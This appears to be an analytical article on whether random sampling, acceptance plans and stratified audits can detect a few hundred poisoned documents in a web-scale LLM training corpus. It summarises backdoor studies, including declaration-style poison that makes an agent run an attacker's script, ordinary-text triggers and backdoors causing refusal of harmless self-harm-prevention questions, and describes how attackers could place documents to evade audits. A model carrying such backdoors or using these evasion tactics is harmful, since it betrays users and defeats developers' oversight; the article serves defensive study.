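# Can sampling audits and pooled testing find rare poisoned documents in huge training corpora?

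## The problem: a few hundred documents among billions

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Without touching the model, the attacker plants text where the developer will later collect it for training. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, the planted text can be a tiny fraction of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of every size the team trained, even when the training data grew more than twentyfold.

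Training sets now contain billions of documents. Factories and hospitals have long looked for rare defects by inspecting random samples of a batch, checking every item, or testing items in groups. A developer can try the same methods to find out whether a training set contains poisoned documents. How well they work on text depends on how rare the poison is and whether an inspector can recognise it.

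### The corpus and who can write into it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the public web, often through Common Crawl, an archive that has gathered more than 250 billion pages over 18 years. Developers extract the plain text, remove duplicates and filter out what looks like junk. One openly published corpus made this way, Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), has 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 tokens per document. Developers then turn the model into an assistant in shorter stages, together called post-training, by training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data (fine-tuning).

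Nobody reads a corpus of that size, and almost anyone can add to it. Anthropic notes in its account of the 2025 experiments that developers collect personal websites and blog posts. An attacker without a site can post comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comment sections on 3.4% of some 180,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl. They estimated that text aimed at a random page had about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a finished corpus after crawling and cleaning. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that attackers could also edit Wikipedia or buy expired web domains that published datasets still point to.

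Some people are already writing with crawlers in mind. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has flooded the web with propaganda. Common Crawl held 37 of its English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Propaganda differs from a backdoor, and DFRLab notes that a page in the crawl has not necessarily reached anyone's training set. Still, 40,000 is 160 times 250. A project called Poison Fountain tries to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting text that damages models, as Futurism reported in January 2026.

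Outsiders can seldom check the result. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases. Of these, 37 met their standard for disclosing the size of the training data, three met it for disclosing the mix of subject domains, and none met it for giving outsiders access to the data. So the auditor of a corpus will usually be its developer or someone the developer lets in.

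### Poisoned documents, triggers and backdoors

A poisoned document is a training document that an attacker wrote or altered to change what the model learns. Sometimes the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, and that harm depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's predictions on clean text worsen roughly as a power of this fraction, so an attacker has to write more to do the same damage as corpora grow.

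A backdoor is a narrower change, a behaviour that the trained model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which can be a string of characters, a topic or a situation. For example, a backdoored model might answer normally but produce nonsense whenever a certain made-up word appears. Someone who knows the word could put it on a web page and spoil the output of any such model that reads the page. In a more dangerous version, the model refuses harmful requests unless the trigger accompanies them. Ordinary evaluations can miss both kinds because testers do not know the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

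### The near-constant count

Before 2025, researchers studying poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the corpus.

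The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. With three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models. They chose a backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense when it sees a trigger, because they could measure this on a freshly pretrained model without further training. They measured the output's perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They compared it with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

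The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. During training of the 7B and 13B models, the triggered output began to break down after the model had seen somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, whether the corpus contained 250 or 500.

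A second set of experiments resumed training an existing 6.9B model from a saved checkpoint and tested a different behaviour, a switch from English to German. The poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same training batch. The researchers suspect that success depends on the number of separate updates on poisoned data, and they do not expect a realistic attack to have such high concentrations of poisoned samples in a batch.

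In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples decided the outcome. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the language switch passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The number needed was near-constant, with a slight dependence on dataset size in the curves the team fitted to these results. Those curves imply that a fine-tuning set a hundred times larger needs only three to five more poisoned examples. For the resumed pretraining runs, the fitted curve did not depend on size at all.

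The result covers only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team also did not show a backdoor that lasts through realistic post-training, and their own smaller tests suggest that it might not. In those tests, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language switch, and fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that taught the correct language brought it close to zero in the 6.9B model. *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of English-French models whose makers poisoned them on purpose, includes a 24B model that switched language on the trigger more than 98% of the time, so size alone gives no protection. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs for a backdoor that hides tool calls in an AI agent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered and their share of the data did not, but the threshold was far higher. Nothing took hold below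 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Some backdoors need even more documents or use ordinary words as triggers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder backdoor, which did not take hold at all with 250 documents.

The finding that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the corpus, has held up in several settings, but the figure of 250 comes from tests of one undemanding behaviour. It is still a sensible number for an auditor to plan for, because it is close to the smallest attack known to work in pretraining, and smaller attacks are harder to find.

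### Why a constant count favours the attacker

If a backdoor takes 250 poisoned documents regardless of corpus size, it gets harder for an auditor to find as the corpus grows, because the clean text that the developer adds makes the poisoned documents rarer. If a backdoor instead required 0.1% of the corpus, one document in 1,000 would be poisoned at any corpus size. An auditor could then read the same few thousand documents each time and expect to find several poisoned ones, while the attacker would have to write more documents for each new generation of models.

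The table shows this calculation for four corpora, at 1,000 tokens per document except in the last row, which uses the actual number of documents.

| Corpus | Documents | Prevalence with 250 poisoned | Documents the attacker must write if 0.1% were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 12 million | 1 in 48,000 | 12,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | 260 million | 1 in 1.04 million | 260,000 |
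| 10 trillion tokens | 10 billion | 1 in 40 million | 10 million |
| 24 trillion tokens (open web corpus) | 23.6 billion | 1 in 94 million | 23.6 million |

The calculations below use the third row as the reference case, with N = 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, of which K = 250 are poisoned. The prevalence is K/N, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Someone reading one document a minute around the clock would come across a poisoned one about every 76 years.

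The reference case is an extrapolation, because its corpus is 38 times the size of the largest one in the 2025 experiments and nobody has published a test of 250 documents at that scale. Real cases will also differ in corpus size and in the number of poisoned documents. Some corpora are smaller, and a more demanding backdoor might take more documents. In a corpus of the reference size, 1,000 poisoned documents would raise the prevalence to 1 in 10 million, and 50,000 would raise it to 1 in 200,000. Anthropic notes that an attacker who can reliably get one page into the corpus could make that page longer, in which case a count of documents would understate the attack. Poisoned documents may also sit together on one website or be scattered over thousands, which affects some search methods a good deal and others hardly at all.

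The defender does have the advantage of moving second, which Anthropic gives as a reason for calling poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". Once the attacker has committed to his documents, the developer can examine the corpus for as long as the budget allows, with tools the attacker may not have foreseen, and can examine the trained model afterwards.

### What an audit can aim for

An audit of a corpus can have any of three goals, and they differ widely in difficulty.

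Presence detection means learning that the corpus contains at least one poisoned document, so a single confirmed find is enough. That find gives the developer reason to pause the training run or look harder at the document's source, but little idea of how many other poisoned documents there are. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would probably have found a poisoned document if there were any.

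Localisation means identifying which documents are poisoned. A developer needs this to trace an attack to its origin, or to remove the poisoned documents and keep the rest of the corpus. In the reference case, full localisation means finding all 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion.

Sufficient removal means taking out enough poisoned documents that the backdoor no longer forms. The experiments of Souly and colleagues make this look attainable, since 100 poisoned documents failed where 250 succeeded. A filter that caught 150 of the 250, or 60%, would have left only 100, the number that failed. The developer would not have to know which deleted documents were poisoned, and could delete a whole suspect class of text if the model does not need it. But the developer knows neither K nor the threshold for the backdoor in question. If there were 500 poisoned documents, the same 60% filter would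 leave 200, and the published runs do not settle whether 200 are enough.

All three goals depend on an inspector that judges individual documents. The inspector can be a person, a classifier (a small model trained to sort texts into classes) or a large language model. Its quality depends on its sensitivity, which is the probability that it flags a poisoned document it examines, and its false-positive rate, which is the probability that it flags a clean one.

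Suppose an inspector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks a batch of 10,000 documents, 10 of which are poisoned. On average, it flags 9 of the poisoned documents and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 clean ones, or about 100, so only about one in twelve of the 109 flagged documents is poisoned. Most of the flags are wrong despite the inspector's fairly low error rates, because clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1. In the reference case, the ratio is 40 million to 1.

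Sensitivity is also harder to estimate than the false-positive rate. A developer can estimate the false-positive rate by running the inspector over ordinary text, since nearly all of it is clean. Estimating sensitivity requires examples of poison, and the developer has only those that people have already found or made for testing. An inspector that catches 90% of known poisons may catch none of a new kind.

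We therefore have to judge any audit method by how many documents must be read, how much computing time it takes, how much clean text must be rechecked or discarded, and what it assumes. A factory inspector who samples bolts from a crate, for example, assumes that a cracked bolt looks cracked on its own, and that nobody made the crack with the inspection in mind.

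## Random sampling and acceptance plans

The simplest way to audit a corpus is to read a random sample of its documents and look for poisoned ones, much as a factory inspector checks a sample of goods. The auditor can calculate in advance the chance of finding one, using a short formula. The formula holds wherever the attacker put the poisoned documents, as long as the auditor recognises one on reading it.

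### The chance of drawing a poisoned document

If an auditor draws a random sample of n documents without replacement from a corpus of N documents, K of which are poisoned, the number of poisoned documents in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution. Detecting poisoning requires at least one poisoned document in the sample, so it is easiest to calculate the chance of drawing none.

Take the poisoned documents one at a time. The sample has n places for N documents, so the first poisoned document stays out of it with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the other N − 1 documents compete for the n places, and the second stays out with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Going on through all K gives a product of K factors:

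P(none) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − K + 1)/(N − K + 1)

In a large corpus K is tiny beside N, and all the factors are almost equal to the first one. That factor is 1 − f, where f = n/N is the sampling fraction. Therefore:

P(at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^K

The size of the corpus now matters only through the sampling fraction f. For a 95% chance of detection, (1 − f)^K must equal 0.05. When f is small, (1 − f)^K is close to e^(−fK), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so the auditor needs a sampling fraction of about 3/K. For 250 poisoned documents, this approximation gives 1.2%, and the full formula gives 1.19%.

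That percentage is the same for every corpus with 250 poisoned documents, so the number of documents to read grows with the size of the corpus. In the 2025 experiments, it is 143,000 for the smallest model, whose corpus has 12 million documents, and 3.1 million for the largest. In the reference case, it is 119 million.

The table applies the formula to the reference case and to two larger attacks on the same corpus. It assumes an inspector who recognises every poisoned document and never flags a clean one. The reading times are for a person who takes one minute per document and works 2,000 hours a year.

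| Documents read | Reading time | Chance of detection, K = 250 | K = 1,000 | K = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 month | 0.025% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 8 years | 2.5% | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 10 million | 83 years | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 119 million | 1,000 years | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks of a few thousand documents, about as many as a small team can read, are nearly useless for detecting an attack that uses 250 poisoned documents and not much better for one that uses 1,000. Sampling a million documents would almost certainly expose an attack that uses 50,000 poisoned documents.

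### The price of reading, and imperfect inspectors

A person would need about a thousand years to read 119 million documents, but a language model can read them all. At 1,000 tokens each, the documents contain 119 billion tokens. A small model at an assumed price of 10 cents per million input tokens would read them for about $12,000, and a large one at $5 would do it for about $600,000. The developer also pays for the model's answers and for the instructions sent with each document, which would add a fifth to the input cost if they were 200 tokens long. These sums are modest for a company that can afford to train on 10 trillion tokens, so the harder question is how well the model recognises poison.

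A poisoned document is found only if it lands in the sample, which has probability f, and the inspector then flags it, which has probability s, the sensitivity. The chance of finding at least one of the K poisoned documents becomes 1 − (1 − sf)^K. To keep this chance at 95%, the auditor has to divide the original sampling fraction by s. An inspector with a sensitivity of 90% has to read 132 million documents, one with 50% has to read 238 million, and one with 10% has to read 1.19 billion. If the sensitivity is below 1.19%, even reading the entire corpus does not reach 95%. At a sensitivity of 1%, a complete reading has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 250.

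A larger sample can make up for a mediocre inspector if the inspector's misses are independent, meaning that missing one poisoned document makes it no more likely to miss the next. If all 250 poisoned documents share a feature that hides them from the inspector, it will miss them all, and a larger sample will not help.

### How an acceptance plan works

Industry already has a version of this procedure, called acceptance sampling. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains it using the example of a company that buys parts in lots, where a lot is a quantity of goods made under uniform conditions. The buyer draws a random sample of n parts from the lot, accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective, and otherwise sends it back. The number c is called the acceptance number, and n and c together make up the plan.

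A plan's operating characteristic curve shows how well it separates good lots from bad ones by plotting the probability that the buyer accepts a lot against the share of defective items in it. In one of the chapter's examples, the buyer inspects 134 parts from a lot of 1,000 and tolerates up to three defective ones. The buyer accepts 97% of lots in which 1% of the parts are defective, but only 8% of lots in which 5% are. A steeper curve separates closer defect rates but requires a larger sample. For a lot of 500 parts, the chapter gives a plan that separates 5% defective from 15% with a sample of 51. Separating 5% from 8% takes a sample of 226.

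One point on the curve is the acceptable quality limit, or AQL, which is the highest average share of defective items that the buyer considers satisfactory over a series of lots. Another is the lot tolerance percent defective, a higher share at which the buyer wants to reject nearly every lot. By convention, plans reject about one lot in 20 at the AQL and accept about one in 10 at the lot tolerance percent defective.

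In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded, which suggests using those two values for a corpus. To distinguish between them at the conventional risks, an auditor would have to read about 6.2% of the corpus, or 620 million documents, and accept the corpus if no more than 10 of those documents were poisoned. This is five times as many documents as presence detection requires. A developer who found 10 poisoned documents would also be very unlikely to train on the rest without investigating further.

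An acceptance number of zero, where a single find is enough to stop, is the natural choice for a corpus. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) allowed buyers the same option for critical defects, meaning those likely to create a hazard or disable a major item such as a ship or missile. A buyer could reject a whole lot because the sample contained one such defect, or have every unit inspected for them.

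With an acceptance number of zero, the operating characteristic curve is (1 − f)^K. An auditor who reads 119 million documents and recognizes every poisoned one among them would pass a corpus with 250 poisoned documents 5% of the time, one with 100 about 30% of the time, and one with 58 half the time. The plan therefore most often misses attacks that are probably too small to work, at least for the simple backdoor in the 2025 experiments.

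### Clean samples, full inspection and early stopping

A zero-acceptance plan usually ends with a clean sample. If that sample has n items, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of defective items is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it follows from the same approximation, e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, as the sampling fraction above. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might mistake their record for proof of safety. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without the complication can rule out only a risk above 1%.

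By the same rule, finding no poisoned documents in a sample of a million puts the upper limit on prevalence at 3 in a million. That would be 30,000 poisoned documents in the reference corpus, 120 times as many as the attacker needs. To lower the limit to 100 poisoned documents, the auditor would have to read 295 million documents and find none poisoned.

The probability that the corpus is clean depends partly on how likely an attack was before the audit, so a confidence limit alone does not give that probability. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a 250-document attack at 10% before the audit. A clean sample of 119 million documents lowers that chance to about 0.6%, while a clean sample of one million lowers it only to 9.8%.

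In the late 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories designed sampling plans in which the buyer inspects every remaining item in a rejected lot and replaces the defective ones. They chose n and c to minimize the average number of items inspected per lot for a given level of protection. That average is n + (1 − P)(N − n), where P is the probability of accepting the lot on the sample alone.

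In the reference case with a perfect inspector, auditing a clean corpus would take 119 million readings. Auditing a poisoned one would take 9.5 billion on average, because the sample triggers a complete inspection 95% of the time. Dodge and Romig measure protection by the average share of defects that remain after this process, which here corresponds to 12.5 poisoned documents. No single audit leaves that number, because the auditor removes all 250 poisoned documents in 95 cases out of 100 and none in the other five. A factory that receives a new lot every day can rely on averages, but a developer may train one large model on the corpus and release it.

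Some plans save work by deciding in stages. In the example with 134 parts, the buyer could inspect 88 first and draw another 88 only if the result is unclear. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, also describes sequential plans, in which the buyer decides after each item whether to accept, reject or continue.

Under a sequential plan, a corpus auditor stops at the first confirmed poisoned document. If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and the auditor reads in random order, the first one turns up after about 40 million documents on average. An auditor who stops there, or at 119 million if nothing has turned up, reads 38 million on average, about a third of the fixed sample. The plan saves no reading on a clean corpus, because each clean document is such weak evidence that the auditor needs all 119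 million.

### What the published standards would catch

Most buyers look up their sampling plans in tables rather than calculate them. The US military developed its tables during the Second World War because it could not inspect all its munitions, and civilian organisations have maintained versions of them since the Army dropped the standard in 1995. The American version, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, is still current, with a revision planned, according to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the international version, ISO 2859-1. Its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), appeared in January.

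A user looks up the lot size to find the sample size, then the AQL to find the acceptance number. Both tables stop far short of the scale of a training corpus. QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) puts all lots above 500,000 items in one class, with a sample of 500, 1,250 or 2,000 depending on how strict the inspection is. The smallest AQL is 0.010%, and its plan is a sample of 1,250 with an acceptance number of zero. *Attribute Sampling Plans* lists the same smallest AQL and top class for the American standard. QCADVISOR's table predates the 2026 edition, but ISO does not mention new quality limits among that edition's main changes.

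In the reference corpus, a sample of 1,250 documents has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of containing a poisoned one. A sample of 2,000 has a 1 in 20,000 chance. The AQL of 0.010% is also far too loose. It corresponds to one million poisoned documents, 4,000 times the number in the reference case, and the plan would still pass a corpus with that many 88% of the time.

An auditor could raise the chance of detection to 47% by dividing the corpus into 20,000 lots of about 500,000 documents and using the tables to draw 1,250 from each. The chance rises only because the auditor would then read 25 million documents, and a single random sample of that size would do equally well.

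The standards exclude searches for defects this rare. The last military edition, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), describes its plans as unsuitable where defects are in the range of parts per million. The prevalence in the reference case is even lower, at 0.025 parts per million.

ISO intends the first part of its sampling standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, while a web corpus is a single lot from millions of unrelated writers. The 1999 edition, which India adopted as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Procedure for Inspection by Attributes* (2000), states that the aim is to get suppliers to maintain quality through the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". A bolt maker who wants to be paid will respond to that pressure, but an attacker loses little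 when a developer throws out a corpus and can try again with the next one.

Another weakness here is that the standards let buyers inspect less after a run of good lots, and the 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping some lots altogether. If a developer treated websites this way, an attacker could publish harmless pages until inspections became rare, then publish poisoned ones.

A separate part of the series, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), fits a corpus better because it covers lots that a buyer inspects in isolation. The user starts by choosing a limiting quality, a defect level that the plan should rarely let through. The calculation for the reference case also starts from a limiting quality, set at 250 poisoned documents in 10 billion.

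### Surveys for freedom from disease

Veterinarians have a problem much closer to the auditor's. Before animals cross a border, someone may have to show that a herd or region is free of an infection, using imperfect tests. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Testing every animal isn't possible, and neither is a perfect test. Veterinarians therefore pick a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that the survey should reliably detect, and calculate how many animals they have to test.

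A formula that Cannon and Roe published in a 1982 manual on livestock surveys is still in use for this. It is an approximation to the hypergeometric calculation above, and for the reference case it also gives 119 million. In 1998, Cameron and Baldock extended the exact calculation to tests with imperfect sensitivity and specificity, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes. (Specificity is the probability that a healthy animal tests negative, or one minus the false-positive rate.)

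Two pig surveys used this method. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a survey for African swine fever that veterinarians planned in a population of 5,000 pigs on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste. They needed only 29 samples because they set the design prevalence at 10% and their test had a sensitivity of 98%. *Use of trachea-bronchial swab qPCR testing to confirm Mycoplasma hyopneumoniae seropositivity* describes a survey for a lung infection in a herd of 6,000 pigs. With a design prevalence of 2.5% and a sensitivity of 75%, the researchers took 162 samples.

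The second survey resembles the reference case in the number of positives, since a prevalence of 2.5% in that herd means 150 infected pigs, which is not far from 250 poisoned documents. The researchers sampled 2.7% of the herd, which gives them a 95% chance of detection under the formula 1 − (1 − sf)^K. Testing 2.7% of a herd takes a few days, but the same percentage of the reference corpus is 270 million documents.

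The comparison does not hold for false positives. In veterinary surveys with an imperfect test, investigators often work out how many positives to expect from a healthy population and report infection only if they find clearly more. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives an example for tapeworm infection, where a region can pass with up to 14 positives among 500 people. The method depends on knowing the test's specificity. If investigators underestimate it, they attribute too many positives to error and may declare an infected region free of disease.

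At the prevalence of the reference case, an auditor cannot detect poisoning by counting positives. An inspector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 132,000 clean documents and three poisoned ones in the required sample of 132 million. The number of clean documents flagged varies by several hundred from sample to sample by chance, so three extra flags would be undetectable in the total. The auditor therefore has to recheck every flagged document with a better inspector. At a minute per document, this would take one person a little over a year, which is feasible for a small team. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would take one person 11 years.

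### Where the attacker puts the documents

When an auditor draws single documents uniformly from the whole corpus, every document has the same chance f of landing in the sample. Poisoned documents may be clustered, as infected animals tend to be in the same barn, and an attacker can place them with the audit in mind, but neither changes their chance of being sampled.

The sample has to be unpredictable. If the auditor always reads the first documents in each file, or selects documents by a rule that others can look up, an attacker can put poisoned documents where the auditor won't check. The sample must also be drawn from everything that goes into training, including late additions.

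Drawing whole groups of documents is much riskier than drawing documents individually. Developers store a large corpus in many files, called shards, and reading a few shards from start to finish is easier than fetching single documents from all of them. Suppose that an auditor reads a random 1.19% of the shards and that all 250 poisoned documents are in one shard. The chance of detection is then 1.19%, compared with 95% if the auditor draws the same amount of text as individual documents. The sample still contains about three poisoned documents on average, but it has a 1.19% chance of containing all 250 and a 98.81% chance of containing none.

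If the attacker spreads the documents evenly over m shards, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − f)^m. This is 11% for 10 shards and 45% for 50, and reaches 95% only when each poisoned document is in a different shard. The same calculation applies to an auditor who picks websites at random and reads every page on them. Thorough shuffling solves the problem for shards, because a shard from a well-shuffled corpus is a random sample of documents.

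Researchers often sample by file. Graf and colleagues, for example, took their web pages from 200 files of a single Common Crawl release. This is a sensible way to estimate how common something is across the web, but it would be a poor way to look for 250 documents that may all be in one place.

Clustering can help the auditor once a uniform sample turns up a poisoned document. The auditor can then read the rest of that document's website, which exposes all of the attacker's poisoned documents if the attacker used only that site. An attacker who posts comments on thousands of unrelated pages avoids this.

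Attackers could also try to lower K by putting more poison into fewer, longer documents. If 25 long documents had the same effect as 250 shorter ones, the auditor would need to sample 11.3% of the corpus for the same 95% chance of drawing at least one. Nobody has shown that this works at this scale. An auditor can guard against it by sampling passages of fixed length instead of whole documents, so that a document with ten times as much poison is about ten times as likely to be sampled.

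### Reading more where attackers can write

Most of the text in a uniform sample is text that an outsider would have found hard to alter. An auditor with some idea of where an attacker could write can divide the corpus into parts, called strata, and sample the suspect ones more heavily.

Pages with comment sections are an obvious stratum, and Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of raw crawled pages. The share in the reference corpus may differ, because filters remove some kinds of page more than others, but at 3.4% the stratum would contain 340 million documents. If all 250 poisoned documents are in this stratum, the auditor still needs to sample 1.19% of it, which is 4 million documents, 29 times fewer than for the whole corpus. Reading them with a language model at $1 per million tokens would cost about $4,000. Graf and colleagues also suggest finding suspect pages by comparing successive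 crawls of the same page and flagging those where new comments have appeared.

The gain disappears if the guess is wrong. If only half the poisoned documents are on comment pages, the auditor must read 8 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding one there, and if none are, reading comment pages won't find any. The auditor should therefore keep part of the budget for the rest of the corpus.

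An auditor who inspects 20 million documents and never misses a poisoned one has a 39% chance of detecting an attack if the sample is spread uniformly, wherever the poisoned documents are. If half the sample comes from comment pages and half from everything else, the chance rises above 99.9% for an attack through comments but falls to 23% for an attack that avoids them. This seems a good trade-off if comments are the most likely route.

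But an attacker who knows about this arrangement will avoid comment pages, and the auditor would then have done better with the uniform sample. If the attacker knows the plan and can add text anywhere equally easily, no division of the budget guarantees a better chance of detection than sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. Real attackers find some places harder to reach than others. Almost anyone can post a comment, while getting text onto a well-run news site is difficult, so it makes sense to sample more heavily where adding text is easy. The auditor should also keep the exact proportions secret.

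### What a find is worth

In the reference case, the sample of 119 million documents contains three poisoned documents on average. Deleting them leaves 247, and the backdoor would very probably still form. To get down to 100, the number that failed to produce a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, a perfect inspector would have to read 60% of the corpus, or 6 billion documents. A large developer can therefore afford to detect the presence of poisoned documents by random sampling, but removing enough of them requires reading most of the corpus.

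Finding a few poisoned documents also doesn't establish the size of the attack. Three poisoned documents in a 1.19% sample imply about 250 in the corpus, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 740. Fifty would probably be harmless, while 740 is about three times what the simple backdoor needed.

The text of the three documents may be more useful than their number. If they share an odd phrase or come from the same source, the developer can easily search all 10 billion documents for that phrase or source. If the attacker varied both the phrasing and the source, the developer knows that someone has poisoned the corpus but still has to find about 247 more documents.

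## What an inspector can and cannot see in a poisoned document

The sample sizes above assume an inspector that recognises every poisoned document it reads, or at least a known share of them. A poisoned document only has to help teach the model to link a trigger to a behaviour, so there is no fixed defect to look for. Researchers have found several ways to teach this link, and some leave nothing suspicious in the text.

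### Gibberish, demonstrations and plain statements

The easiest poison to recognise is the kind that Souly and colleagues used, a rare string followed by gibberish. A person would notice it, and a program that measures perplexity should flag it because random text is hard to predict. But the web contains a lot of harmless gibberish, such as pages with broken character encoding, so the program would also flag many clean documents.

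Backdoors that do more than spoil the output need poisoned documents with meaningful content. Hu and colleagues wanted to backdoor an AI agent that types commands on a user's computer, so that a trigger would make it download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so the backdoor amounts to control of the machine. The team trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then put each model through three stages of post-training on clean data, the last on command-line tasks.

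The researchers wrote two kinds of poison. One is a demonstration, an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. It includes the formatting markers that chat systems use to separate speakers. An attacker would not know which format the developer will choose, so the team used 32 public formats and left out the one its own models would later see. An inspector can easily search for the formatting and can notice that the assistant's reply does not fit the request.

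A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose. One is a programmer's note about a routine repair, which mentions in passing that a certain folder now sets off an installation step. That step is the malicious command. Others are forum answers, manuals or lists of software changes. A language model wrote them from a grid of 20 domains, 500 topics per domain and 50 styles, so they share little except the rule and the attacker's address, which a search for strings repeated across documents might pick up. Someone who reads only one has weak grounds for suspicion, since genuine installation guides also tell people to download and run scripts.

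The declarations also worked better as poison. With the more successful of two triggers, the 4B model produced the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts when poisoned with declarations, against 3.2% with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites the response pattern taught by demonstrations but never corrects what the model learns as fact from declarations.

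### Triggers made of ordinary text

The 92.7% success rate is for a trigger that nobody would notice, file paths containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which would occur naturally on the company's own machines. The other trigger, a run of unusual punctuation marks, succeeded on 10.5% of prompts at the same poison rate of 0.1%. An attacker would have to place those marks where the agent would read them, for example on a web page. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

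The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so a developer could not disable it by blocking the paths found in an audit. The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the two larger ones. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the unpoisoned one scored 58.3%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

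However, this attack used far more than 250 documents, with about 500,000 declarations at the 0.1% level. If a corpus of the reference size contained that many, an inspector who recognised them all would need to read only 60,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one. The researchers also tried smaller amounts, but only with the punctuation trigger and in single training runs. With 2,500 documents, the 4B model issued the command on 1.4% of about 1,000 prompts, and never when the trigger was absent. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%, a drop the researchers attribute to noise. The minimum number of documents needed for the file-path trigger is unknown. All the runs used a corpus of the same size, so they do not show whether the number of documents or their share matters for this backdoor.

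A trigger can also be a whole subject. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who offers developers fine-tuning data that raises their scores on a popular test and contains a backdoor. One trigger was any text about AI, which made the model label a tweet as negative. Another was any harmless question about preventing self-harm or drug overdoses, which the model learned to refuse. The researchers took existing questions on the chosen subject and changed only the answers. The backdoor worked in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario they tested, with success rates between 82% and 100%.

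A refusal of that kind looks like one from an overcautious assistant. It becomes suspicious only when someone sees that the data contain refusals for nearly every question on one subject and answers to the rest.

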